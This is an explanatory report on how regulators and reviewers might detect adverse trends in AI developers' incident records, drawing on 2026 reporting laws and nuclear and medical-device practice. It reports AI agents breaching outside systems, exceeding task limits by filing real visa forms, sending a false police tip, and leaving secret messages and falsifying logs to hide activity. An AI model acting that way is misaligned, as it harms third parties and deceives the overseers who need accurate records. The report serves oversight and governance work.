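# Detecting adverse trends in AI developers' incident and safety records

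## Incident records and who can see them

An adverse trend in an AI developer's safety record is a sustained worsening, or a repetition of similar failures, that points to a weakness in the developer's practice. The term excludes changes explained by more use, better detection or chance. Supervisors of nuclear plants, airlines, medical devices and banks have long looked for such trends in the firms they oversee. The need to look for them in AI developers became pressing in 2026. In July, OpenAI discovered that AI agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps with little human supervision. Other developers disclosed their own incidents. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security firm Mitiga counted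 roughly 30 published accounts of unauthorised actions by agents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta between July and October.

An outsider can learn little from a single incident about whether a company is getting safer. A series of incidents may reveal more, although the count can also rise because the company's systems are used more or because people search for incidents more thoroughly. No AI regulator is known to have a settled procedure for finding trends in a developer's record. The available methods come from other industries, and all of them need a record that somebody outside the company can see.

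### Basic terms

An *incident* is an event in which an AI system, or a developer's handling of it, caused harm or broke a safety limit. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes one at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. A model being tested had to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. The practice copy failed to load, and the model submitted the real form on a live State Department website instead. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August. The department processed none of them, but the episode counts as an incident because the model went beyond the limits of its task.

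A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not. TechRadar reported that some of Anthropic's incidents involved test machines that had a live internet connection because of a misunderstanding with an outside evaluation partner. If somebody had noticed the connection before the test began, the same misunderstanding would have produced a near miss.

The *incident record* is the developer's log of incidents and near misses, with their causes and the actions taken. Anthropic's record, for example, would have an entry for a model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July 2026. Anthropic detected the tip 72 days later and told the police in early October. A useful entry includes all three dates.

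A *finding* is a deficiency that a regulator or auditor has formally documented. An allegation in a lawsuit is not a finding. An auditor might find that nobody at a developer was responsible for confirming that a test environment was closed. A *corrective action* is a change that prevents an incident from recurring by removing its cause. For example, OpenAI restricted internet access from its test environments after the Hugging Face breach.

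Published counts often follow other definitions. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) treats near misses as one kind of incident, and notes that no consensus definition had emerged by July 2025. US federal agencies have since adopted a narrower term, the "super intelligence control incident" ("super intelligence" being the Trump administration's name for AI). It means significant uninstructed action by an agent that compromises the limits its operator set on the task or on human oversight. Such action counts even if nobody outside the company notices any effect, but not if an attacker induced it, for example by planting instructions in a web page the agent reads. A developer's count of control incidents could therefore be lower than a journalist's count of incidents without either being wrong.

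### Reviewers and their powers

Under SB 53, California's 2025 law on advanced AI, the state's Office of Emergency Services receives and reviews reports of certain events, and the Attorney General can seek civil penalties from a developer that does not comply. The Attorney General can also investigate under other laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation of OpenAI in September 2026 and sued the company on 16 November, alleging public nuisance and a violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law.

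His investigation shows how much a legal power can add to the public record. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports the state's allegation that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 loss-of-control incidents by the time of the suit but had told investigators of more than 80. If the figures are right, anyone who relied on published accounts saw about a third of the incidents. No court has tested the allegation, and the larger figure does not mean 80 successful attacks. The Mitiga executive also estimated a total of over 80, but for all four companies together, which suggests that outsiders were well short of the full number. Even the state seems to have had more trouble getting details of the incidents than a count. Bonta said that OpenAI had failed to give detailed information on dozens of the other incidents, according to Lecher (2026), *California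 is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*. OpenAI disputes that it has been secretive. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, a spokesperson called the company's effort to understand such activity "extensive and transparent" and said the suit singled it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified.

Legislators can also demand records, with mixed results. By September, members of Congress had asked OpenAI for key documents "to little avail," according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Democrats won both chambers in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes incoming committee chairs who promise investigations and subpoenas.

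An auditor paid by the developer can demand what the contract allows, plus anything a statute adds. California law adds very little. SB 1047 would have required annual third-party audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. An earlier version of SB 53 required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement in response to opposition, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. SB 53 still requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. Illinois SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. Such audits can help detect trends only if the auditor may read the incident record itself, including minor entries, and compare one year with the next.

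Outside investigators invited by a developer have the least secure access, because the developer decides what they may examine. OpenAI let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate the Hugging Face breach, and much of what the public knows about the agents' conduct comes from their late August report. But OpenAI limited them to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it acknowledged having detected irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how effectively it had investigated and remedied the problem. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that the report was good but hardly touched on organisational failures. For someone reviewing trends, those failures are the more important omission, because an inquiry into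 one event over 18 days cannot show whether the same weakness had caused earlier events or whether anyone had tried to fix it.

### The need for minor events

Any one developer has too few serious incidents to show a pattern. According to Paper Notes' *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, a summary of the 2025 paper of that name, hospital studies found that fewer than 1 per cent of safety events caused serious injury, while 18 per cent caused minor injury and 82 per cent caused none. Nobody has shown that AI developers' events divide in the same way, but if they did, a reviewer who received only the serious events from a developer with 200 events in a year would see at most one. The full record would also include about 36 events with minor harm and 164 with no harm, enough to sort by cause, team and month.

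Sorting incidents by cause can reveal a shared weakness. If the only entry is one grave incident in which a team failed to say that a test was live, the reviewer cannot tell whether such failures are habitual. Seven harmless entries with the same cause make a habit far more likely. According to Hoefer, a body of reports can also reveal which safeguards catch failures, which behaviours occur together, and which events look alarming in a test but rarely progress towards harm. Minor events are imperfect evidence, because the number recorded depends heavily on how hard a developer looks for them and how willing its staff are to write them down. That is a reason to collect them carefully and to record how each one came to light.

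### What California's law brings in

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", which are those that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Where the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Four kinds of event qualify:

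- unauthorised access to, or alteration or removal of, a model's weights (the numerical parameters that training adjusts) that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

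"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or a model's escape from control.

The reporting threshold doesn't take repetition into account, so if ten lesser events share a cause, none of them has to be reported. For an incident that does qualify, the statute requires the report to include four items: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it was associated with internal use of a model. The statute doesn't require the cause or the corrective action, so unless the office asks for more, its staff could not sort the reports by cause, however many they received.

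Outsiders other than the state receive even less. The reports are exempt from California's public records law. The Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services may pass them to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first strongly consider trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security, according to the text at Counsel Stack. The office must also give the Legislature a yearly account of the incidents it has reviewed, and California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* says the first is due on 1 January 2027. The forum summary *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* says this account will be anonymised and aggregated. Readers may learn something about the industry from it, but they cannot use it to detect a trend at one company.

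Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. These summaries cover what might happen, and the law does not require them to list past incidents.

### The Hugging Face breach falls below the threshold

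On 10 August 2026 Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing that the state's reporting law, SB 53, had not required a report on the best-known AI incident of the year. He said that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local.

The answer is understandable given the terms of the statute. No account of the breach mentions death, injury or damage near a billion dollars, so only the provision on deception could apply. METR found that agents had left one another secret messages and falsified parts of their activity logs, which looks like deception of the developer. The provision has an exception for evaluations, but it is narrower than press summaries suggest and covers only those designed to elicit deceptive behaviour. OpenAI was testing skill at cyberattack, so a developer could not rely on the exception with much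 confidence. But the provision also requires materially increased catastrophic risk, and an official could reasonably conclude that an intrusion with limited damage did not demonstrate it.

A spokesperson for the office defended the result, saying that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, believes that the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the breach, though he has an obvious interest in that conclusion. SB 53 also failed to cover the unauthorised access to outside systems that Anthropic and Meta disclosed, and a May incident in which OpenAI's agents reportedly took over a German website. A regulator that relied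 on SB 53 reports alone would have had no incidents on file for a year in which several developers had repeated, similar failures.

On 22 August, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* describes a proposal for explicit duties to monitor models during training and evaluation, with cybersecurity measures throughout development. Better monitoring would add records to the company's own log, but would not by itself give the state any of them.

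### Other states and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027, requires large developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one occurred, a much shorter deadline than in California's SB 53. The reports go to a new office within New York's Department of Financial Services. Legislators took much of the Act's final wording from SB 53, so it keeps most of that law's focus on grave events.

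The European Union's AI Act imposes two separate duties to report serious incidents. Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the most capable class, must document these incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, a unit of the European Commission, and where appropriate to national authorities. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, must report to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened. The deadline is 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The 2026 amending law, the Omnibus, postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Under both duties, a "serious incident" is one that has led to death or serious damage to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach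 of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment.

The Code of Practice, a voluntary document that model providers can use to show that they comply, specifies the reporting deadlines for general-purpose models. Providers have 2 days to report disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. The Code also comes closer to trend review than the statutes do. A signatory's report on a serious incident should include the cause and any patterns in its monitoring that plausibly relate to the incident, such as data on near misses. However, the AI Office receives the near-miss data only after a serious incident, which is late for a warning.

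OpenAI notified EU authorities of the Hugging Face breach, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara for the AI governance think tank GovAI. The brief notes that the EU regime requires neither an independent external investigation nor routine sharing of lessons with other developers.

### The federal demands of October 2026

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI. In October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the White House's task force on advanced AI, the Super Intelligence Force, said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and move quickly to remedy any harm. Days later, the task force put Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, in charge of designing a process for these disclosures.

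On 16 October the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, which works on cyber defence, published ten voluntary "key practices" for incidents during training and evaluation. They are the only US measures covered here that expressly invite reports of near misses, which the agencies define as events that did not become incidents but presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a developer first meets its legal reporting duties, then voluntarily shares information on incidents and near misses with dedicated centres at NIST and the NSA, focusing on what the agent did without permission and why. The practices also call for tamper-resistant logs, a check for similar failures in similar agents, and an after-action report. A developer that followed all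 ten would have most of the information a trend reviewer needs, but nothing requires it to share that information.

| Regime | Triggering event | Deadline | Recipient | Minor or repeated events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Four kinds of critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority for the 24-hour notice | Do not count |
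| New York RAISE Act | Safety incident, largely as in California | 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Largely as in California |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Serious incident | Without undue delay | AI Office; national authorities where appropriate | Do not count |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious incident | 2 to 15 days, by type of harm | AI Office | Near-miss data only alongside a serious incident |
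| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious incident | 2 to 15 days, by type of harm | National market surveillance authority | Do not count |
| White House demand | Incidents involving a developer's models | Immediately | Federal officials, by a process still in design in October 2026 | Not specified |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | Control incident or near miss | None; voluntary | Centres at NIST and the NSA | Near misses count |

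Reporting deadlines like these usually start when the developer learns of the event, so slow detection can delay a report for months without breaking the rule. The false tip in Philadelphia went undetected for 72 days. Anthropic then told the police within about two weeks, which would have satisfied a 15-day rule, but the police still complained of a roughly two-month delay. A reviewer who receives only the date of the report cannot tell whether detection is getting faster or slower.

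Developers also share information with each other. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement among companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, but adds that details of its use are unclear. NIST's workshop slides, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguish this kind of sharing from incident reporting, which means formally notifying a designated government body, so a company can share information with other developers without reporting anything to a regulator.

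### Changes under discussion at the end of 2026

MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that in November NIST set out plans to revise its main guidance on incident response, possibly adding a part on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions, and to examine what AI-specific reporting requires. Congress has several competing bills. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced one of them, the AI Kill Switch Act, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. It would require incidents to be reported to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, but would cover only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" and only systems offered to third parties. The bill might therefore not cover the breach that prompted it, which began inside a test and involved an unreleased model (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries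 an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026).

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on incident reporting. Trahan circulated an outline on 19 November that would instead preserve more protective state laws, but no revised text had followed a week later. Anthropic has shared its own draft bill with members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill would send reports of major safety incidents to the Department of Commerce and override some state rules. It would also require outside evaluators, registered with the department, to review each developer regularly and report certain imminent risks within 72 hours. An evaluator with a legal duty to the government would have a more secure position than an investigator invited by a company. In *Priorities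 And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects bipartisan interest, with scope and timing uncertain under divided government.

### GovAI's recommendations and the objections

GovAI's brief is the most direct attempt to close the gap that the Hugging Face breach exposed. It makes seven recommendations to policymakers:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
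2. Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways to attribute an action to a particular agent.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Encourage early and candid reports through pilot "safe harbour" arrangements, which limit the legal consequences of what a developer discloses.
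7. Require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they carry out the changes, and spread the lessons across the industry.

Near misses and internal tests matter most for trend review because they make up most of the 2026 record. The seventh recommendation would add corrective actions, which reviewers need to judge whether a repeated failure came before or after the intended fix. Preserved data would let a reviewer reclassify old events when a new cause is discovered.

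Critics of wider reporting object first to the burden. Jacobs reported in *California becomes first state to require AI companies to disclose safety protocols* that, when Newsom signed SB 53, the lobbying group Chamber of Progress warned that the law could discourage startups, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz thought its approach could slow innovation and entrench the largest companies. Senator Ted Cruz objected to a patchwork of state rules. The startup argument has limited force because the duty begins at 10^26 training operations and the companies with known incidents are among the richest in the industry. The patchwork is a more practical worry, since one event could require reports to California, New York and the EU under different deadlines and definitions. SB 53 partly addresses this by letting the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal reporting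 standard in place of its own.

Incident reporting also creates work for the office that receives the reports, though this gets less attention. The office must review every critical safety incident report that a developer submits, and if developers also had to report each near miss separately, the few important reports could be hard to find. Periodically submitting a table of minor events, with their dates, types and causes, would be less work for both sides. The quarterly summaries that large developers must already send to California would be a good place for it.

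Confidentiality is the harder objection. Hoefer points out that a candid report shows what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, which is as useful to plaintiffs and prosecutors as to people trying to prevent a recurrence. The California suit gives developers a concrete reason to worry, because the state now cites against OpenAI a count of more than 80 incidents that, by the state's own account, OpenAI gave to state investigators. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* and GovAI both propose safe harbours as the remedy. A regulator may then lose some power to punish the conduct it learns about. Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how much developers would otherwise hold back, and nobody has good evidence on that yet.

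Reports can leave out some sensitive material. A precise account of how an agent reached an outside system might help an attacker or expose a trade secret, and a trend reviewer seldom needs it. The reviewer can compare one quarter with the next using the dates of occurrence and discovery, the type of event, the organisational cause, the severity and the corrective action, if the developer records these for small events as well as large ones.

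## What counts as an adverse trend

A reviewer with a developer's full incident record still needs a rule for deciding which patterns matter. None of the AI reporting regimes described above supplies one. US nuclear regulation and EU medical-device law both do, but each covers only about half of what a reviewer needs. American nuclear inspectors look for several failures that reveal the same weakness, which doesn't require statistics. European device manufacturers must look for a statistically significant rise in minor incidents, whatever the cause.

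### The nuclear definition

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) checks how well nuclear plant operators find and fix their own problems. Its inspectors follow Inspection Procedure 71152, *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R)* (2026), the latest version of which took effect on 1 September 2026. Under this procedure, an adverse trend "should be supported by several examples which indicate a performance or programmatic weakness". The weakness must also affect one of the NRC's criteria for a sound programme, such as staff recording even minor problems. The NRC doesn't specify how many examples count as "several", and it has separate rules for weaknesses that affect many areas of a plant's work.

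NRC inspectors review trends at each plant twice a year, looking for repeated or closely related problems that might indicate a more serious one. Much of what they read is outside the plant's main log: lists of troublesome equipment, lists of repairs that staff had to redo, audit reports, self-assessments, the backlog of corrective actions, and notes of "workarounds", the extra steps that operators take to compensate for faulty equipment. The NRC budgets 20 to 24 hours per site for the two reviews. That is enough time only because plant operators already sort their problems into lists. Anyone reviewing an AI developer that kept no such lists would have to compile them first.

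Inspectors write up a potential adverse trend as an "observation", which describes how the trend relates to the NRC's criteria and what the operator has done about it. An observation can include minor violations or a trend too slight to justify a finding. It puts the pattern on record early, with little consequence for the operator if the pattern turns out not to be a problem. Inspectors can also leave a concern for a more detailed follow-up later in the year or for the team inspection held every three years.

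Inspectors may also review findings or events from a longer period for common causes. They should focus on whether the findings have similar causes and whether those causes are a separate concern. The NRC warns them not to aggregate the findings, that is, not to treat several small ones as a large one. Suppose an auditor documents three deficiencies at an AI developer in a year: a report filed late, an account left open after an employee resigned, and an error in a published test score. These have little in common. Three tests that ran on live networks because one team had not told another would be more worrying, even if each did less harm.

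How widely similar failures are spread also matters. According to the NRC, repeated failures to follow procedures in one area of a plant's work may indicate a weakness in part of the organisation, while the same failures in several areas may indicate a broader concern.

### The medical-device definition

Article 88 of *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), the EU's law on medical devices, requires manufacturers to report "any statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity" of non-serious incidents or expected side effects. A rise in minor incidents can therefore trigger a report under this law, but not under California's SB 53.

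A statistically significant rise in incidents triggers the duty only if the incidents could significantly affect the balance between the device's benefits and risks. They must also have led, or be capable of leading, to risks that are unacceptable when weighed against the intended benefits. A rise in faint skin marks from a heart monitor's adhesive pads would probably not qualify.

The baseline is the frequency or severity of incidents that the manufacturer could foresee for that device, or for its category, over a specific period. The manufacturer states it in the technical documentation and product information. It also chooses the statistical method and the observation period, and records both in its plan for monitoring the device after sale. Because the plan fixes the method beforehand, a manufacturer cannot easily switch to one that hides an increase. However, it could forecast so many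 incidents that no realistic number would exceed the baseline. National authorities have some protection against this, since they may assess trend reports themselves and require the manufacturer to act. The European Commission's draft guidance, *Manufacturer Trend Report Document*, describes further information that manufacturers should send with the standard form.

Article 88 does not require manufacturers to check for weaknesses in their organisation. If incidents occur at the foreseen rate, the manufacturer has no increase to report, even if the same careless step causes every one of them. A nuclear inspector would probably notice the shared cause, but an inspector who looks for similar causes could miss a slow rise in incidents that look unrelated. The definition of an adverse trend used here therefore covers both sustained worsening and repeated similar failures.

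### The parts of a usable definition

The two rules suggest six things that a reviewer should settle before looking at the numbers. The indicator is what the reviewer counts or measures. Exposure is the amount of activity in which an incident could have occurred. Adjusting for it keeps a developer from looking worse merely because it is busier. The baseline is the earlier level used for comparison, and the time window is the period over which the reviewer counts. Direction is whether a rise or a fall is worse. The decision rule is the result that will prompt an examination. The last column of the table gives an invented example.

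| Part | NRC trend review | Article 88 | Example for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Repeated or closely related problems, and their causes | Frequency or severity of non-serious incidents and expected side effects | Incidents in which an agent acted outside its task |
| Exposure | Not specified | Left to the manufacturer's method | Per million agent runs |
| Baseline | None; inspectors compare with criteria for a sound programme | Foreseeable frequency or severity | Average rate over the previous four quarters |
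| Time window | Six months | Observation period in the manufacturer's plan | One quarter |
| Direction | No rise required | Increase | Increase |
| Decision rule | Several examples that indicate a weakness | Statistically significant increase with unacceptable risk | Two successive quarters above a limit set in advance |

Whether a record shows an adverse trend can depend on which periods are compared. Suppose a developer had 2, 3, 6, 3, 2 and 2 incidents in six successive quarters. Incidents tripled between the first quarter and the third, but they fell from 11 in the first three quarters to 7 in the last three. Both calculations are correct, and an analyst could choose either window to suit a conclusion.

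It can be hard to tell whether a change in the number of reports is adverse. More near-miss reports may mean that staff have become more willing to write them. A falling count can deserve as much attention as a rising one, because staff may have set their threshold for reporting too high. The NRC treats a lack of self-reported problems in one part of a plant as a possible sign of this.

Severity needs its own indicator because it can fall while the number of incidents rises, or the reverse. On 9 October 2026 Anthropic disclosed the false police tip along with other unintended actions by its models on outside websites. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* notes that the company considered them less severe than some of its earlier incidents. A reviewer who accepted that assessment would have recorded more incidents and a lower average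 severity in the same month. Article 88 avoids this problem by making an increase in either the number or the severity of incidents reportable.

### Patterns that are easily mistaken for a trend

A single severe event can justify immediate action, but it is very weak evidence of whether a developer's record is getting better or worse. The Hugging Face breach would have been just as serious if OpenAI's record had been improving for a year beforehand. The breach becomes part of a pattern only if its investigators find weaknesses that explain other events.

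A repeated event is stronger evidence, especially if the developer has already tried to fix the cause. The 2013 version of the NRC's nuclear procedure, *Problem Identification and Resolution*, gave repeated failures to meet a technical limit as a possible example of an adverse performance trend. Deciding what to count as one event is difficult. A reviewer could record Anthropic's 20 visa applications as 20 events, as two (one for May and one for August), or as one event with a single cause. Any of these is defensible if the reviewer counts the same way every time, but counting similar applications as 20 events one year and as one event the next would make the record appear to improve when only the counting method had changed.

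A high but stable level is a different problem from a trend, and the NRC looks for both in allegations, which are safety complaints it receives about a plant. One warning sign is a step increase over the previous period, for example to at least double the industry average. Another is a volume far above the average for at least two consecutive years, for example more than three times the average. A plant can meet the second test without any rise. Similarly, an AI developer with ten incidents per million agent runs in every quarter has no adverse trend, though it may well have an unacceptable safety record. Trend review also needs a fixed limit, because a reviewer who compares such a company only with its own past will miss the high level.

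A signal is a result that crosses a stated rule, and it only starts an examination. If the invented developer in the table exceeds its limit for two quarters, that is a signal. It becomes an adverse trend if the reviewer finds a weakness in the developer's practice and can rule out increased use, better detection and chance. Both the EU and the NRC ask for something in writing before anyone reaches that conclusion. In the EU, the manufacturer reports the increase and the authorities may then assess it. At the NRC, the inspector records a "potential" adverse trend, which allows for the possibility of error.

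### Indicators of safety practice

Incidents show that something has already gone wrong, and a developer may have too few of them to analyse. Changes in how the developer works can give earlier warning. The NRC's trend review relies heavily on such evidence, and much of it has a close equivalent at an AI developer.

Trends in overdue corrective actions are the simplest to measure. The reviewer needs each action's due and completion dates. The reviewer should look at the age of the unfinished actions as well as their number, because a company can shrink its backlog by closing the easy ones first while the hard ones get older.

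Exceptions show how often a developer departs from its own rules. Nuclear engineers record a "use-as-is" decision when they keep equipment in service that does not meet its specification. A comparable entry at an AI developer would be a manager's permission to run agents without the usual monitoring. Other departures happen without permission. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a post by Zvi Mowshowitz on the blog thezvi, lists lapses that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026, including a case of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources, and repeated training on a type of data that the company had meant to avoid. A reviewer should count approved exceptions and unapproved lapses separately, because a rise in exceptions points to management decisions, while a rise in lapses points to poor control.

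Loosened acceptance criteria are harder to spot, since a developer that relaxes a test will pass it more easily. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that one of Anthropic's thresholds for novel weapons, which used to cover AI that can "significantly help" people who want to build them, now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic acknowledges in its report that its models may give such people significant uplift, but concludes that they do not meet the new threshold. They might have met the old one. The new wording could still be better if it describes the dangerous capability more precisely, but a reviewer who saw only the result, "threshold not met", would not know that the threshold had changed.

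Shortened testing can be measured in days, staff hours or the number of cases tried before a release. The reason for the change matters, because better tools can do the same work faster. In May 2026, the NRC changed its main team inspection from every two years to every three and narrowed its scope. This reduced the checking of nuclear plants but did not show that any plant had become less safe. Similarly, an AI developer's cut in testing from six weeks to three does not by itself show that its systems are less safe, although here the reviewer can ask what the team left out.

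The share of problems that outsiders find indicates how well a developer watches its own systems. The NRC counts it against a plant operator if inspectors identify several trends the operator had missed. Infosecurity Magazine reports that an outside group, the Nightingale Collective, found about 18,000 posts on a small German wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. If outsiders found a growing share of a company's incidents, its monitoring would be falling behind.

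However, the share of outside discoveries is only informative if outsiders are able to find incidents. A developer could have a low share simply because its victims did not notice the incidents. The Philadelphia police did not know about the false tip until Anthropic told them, because the tip had gone to spam. The Australian government did not notice when an OpenAI agent gained access to files on a health-statistics portal. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why government systems had missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

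### Gradual acceptance of deviations

Safety practices can decline through a series of small decisions, each of which seems reasonable to the people making it. Safety researchers often call this the normalisation of deviance. For example, a developer's rules might require a named person to confirm, before each test, that the test machines have no internet connection. One week that person is away and a release is due, so a manager lets the test go ahead without confirmation, and nothing goes wrong. The next manager who needs an exception can point to the first, and after a dozen uneventful tests the confirmation begins to look like a formality. Somebody then makes the step optional in the checklist.

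The official figures improve at that point. The developer had a growing number of exceptions in the spring and has none in the autumn, because skipping the step no longer breaks a rule. To avoid being misled, a reviewer can apply the spring checklist to the autumn tests. If fewer tests would have passed it, practice has worsened, even though the developer complies with its current rules.

The NRC's guidance addresses this process by directing inspectors to look for signs that an operator has come to accept a long-standing fault, such as "use-as-is" decisions, revised acceptance criteria, reduced safety margins and repeated work orders for the same equipment. The NRC strengthened its reviews of long-standing problems in 2003, after the discovery that leaking boric acid had eaten a large cavity into the steel lid of the reactor vessel at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In the team inspection,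 inspectors now look back at least five years on some problems, and boric acid build-up is one of the suggested subjects. A six-month comparison would be a poor way to detect such a problem, since each half-year looks much like the one before.

AI developers have much shorter histories, and five years would cover several generations of models. A reviewer could instead go back to the first written version of each safety rule and list every later change, with its date, the reason for it and whether it tightened or loosened the rule.

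### Anthropic's policy rewrite as a test case

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. The first version, from September 2023, defined capability levels and the safeguards each required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. On 24 February 2026, the company replaced the policy with version 3.0. Firstpost reported that the company had confirmed it was dropping the promise to pause, citing heightened competition and a lack of effective regulation.

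The case for calling this a decline is that Anthropic, under commercial pressure, removed its promise to stop if safeguards were inadequate. That promise was an acceptance criterion, and the NRC lists revised acceptance criteria as a warning sign. Many outsiders who follow the company closely concluded that it had broken its commitments, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The Next Web reported later changes that fit the same reading, including weaker biology safeguards on a public model and the reworded threshold.

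Anthropic's defenders dispute that it broke a commitment. Holden Karnofsky, in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that Anthropic always had the power to revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He concedes that it was easy to get the impression of a binding promise. A commenter on the LessWrong copy replies that Anthropic employees had never described the policy to them as conditional on other companies, and that the text read as unconditional. Whether Anthropic kept its word affects how far a reviewer should trust its next commitment, but it cannot establish whether the company's safety work got worse.

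There is a better argument against reading the change as a decline. By GovAI's account of Anthropic's reasons, the old policy gave the company a motive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, since doing so could force a pause. A rule that discourages candour may produce worse practice than a weaker rule. The new policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), also added duties by providing for a Frontier Safety Roadmap, regular Risk Reports and external review of those reports. The lapses that Mowshowitz lists come from the August Risk Report, so outsiders have learned about some failures through the policy that critics regard as a retreat. External review has been slower to appear. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in the company's governance, can demand an outside audit of the reports but had not done so.

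The rewrite can therefore fairly be recorded as evidence of a loosened criterion, but not yet of an adverse trend in practice. To test for such a trend, a reviewer would check whether each of Anthropic's major training runs and releases since 24 February would have met the old requirement for safeguards. If they all would have, the company changed its promise but not its practice, whereas if several would not, the promise had been keeping safeguards at the required level and removing it did real damage. Outsiders do not have the information to carry out this check.

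The reviewer should also look for tightened safeguards, which attract less attention, because a list of relaxations alone would make almost any company appear to be in decline. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published in August, describes extending the company's after-the-fact monitoring to most of its internal use of agents. The company also asked organisations that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to a set of best practices. In October it restricted some kinds of internet access during testing.

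Frequent revision makes the comparison harder. Version 2.2 of the policy was in effect for more than nine months. Anthropic then put three more versions into effect within about three months of version 3.0, by 26 May. The company's list of versions includes a marked-up comparison for each of those three but not for version 3.0, which had the largest changes. A reviewer who wanted a fixed baseline would have to construct one by hand from version 2.2.

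### Two measures of delay

Two useful indicators of a developer's practice are time to detect, which runs from an incident to the developer's discovery of it, and time to notify, which runs from that discovery to the notice sent to the people affected. They depend on different parts of the organisation, so a reviewer learns more from measuring them separately.

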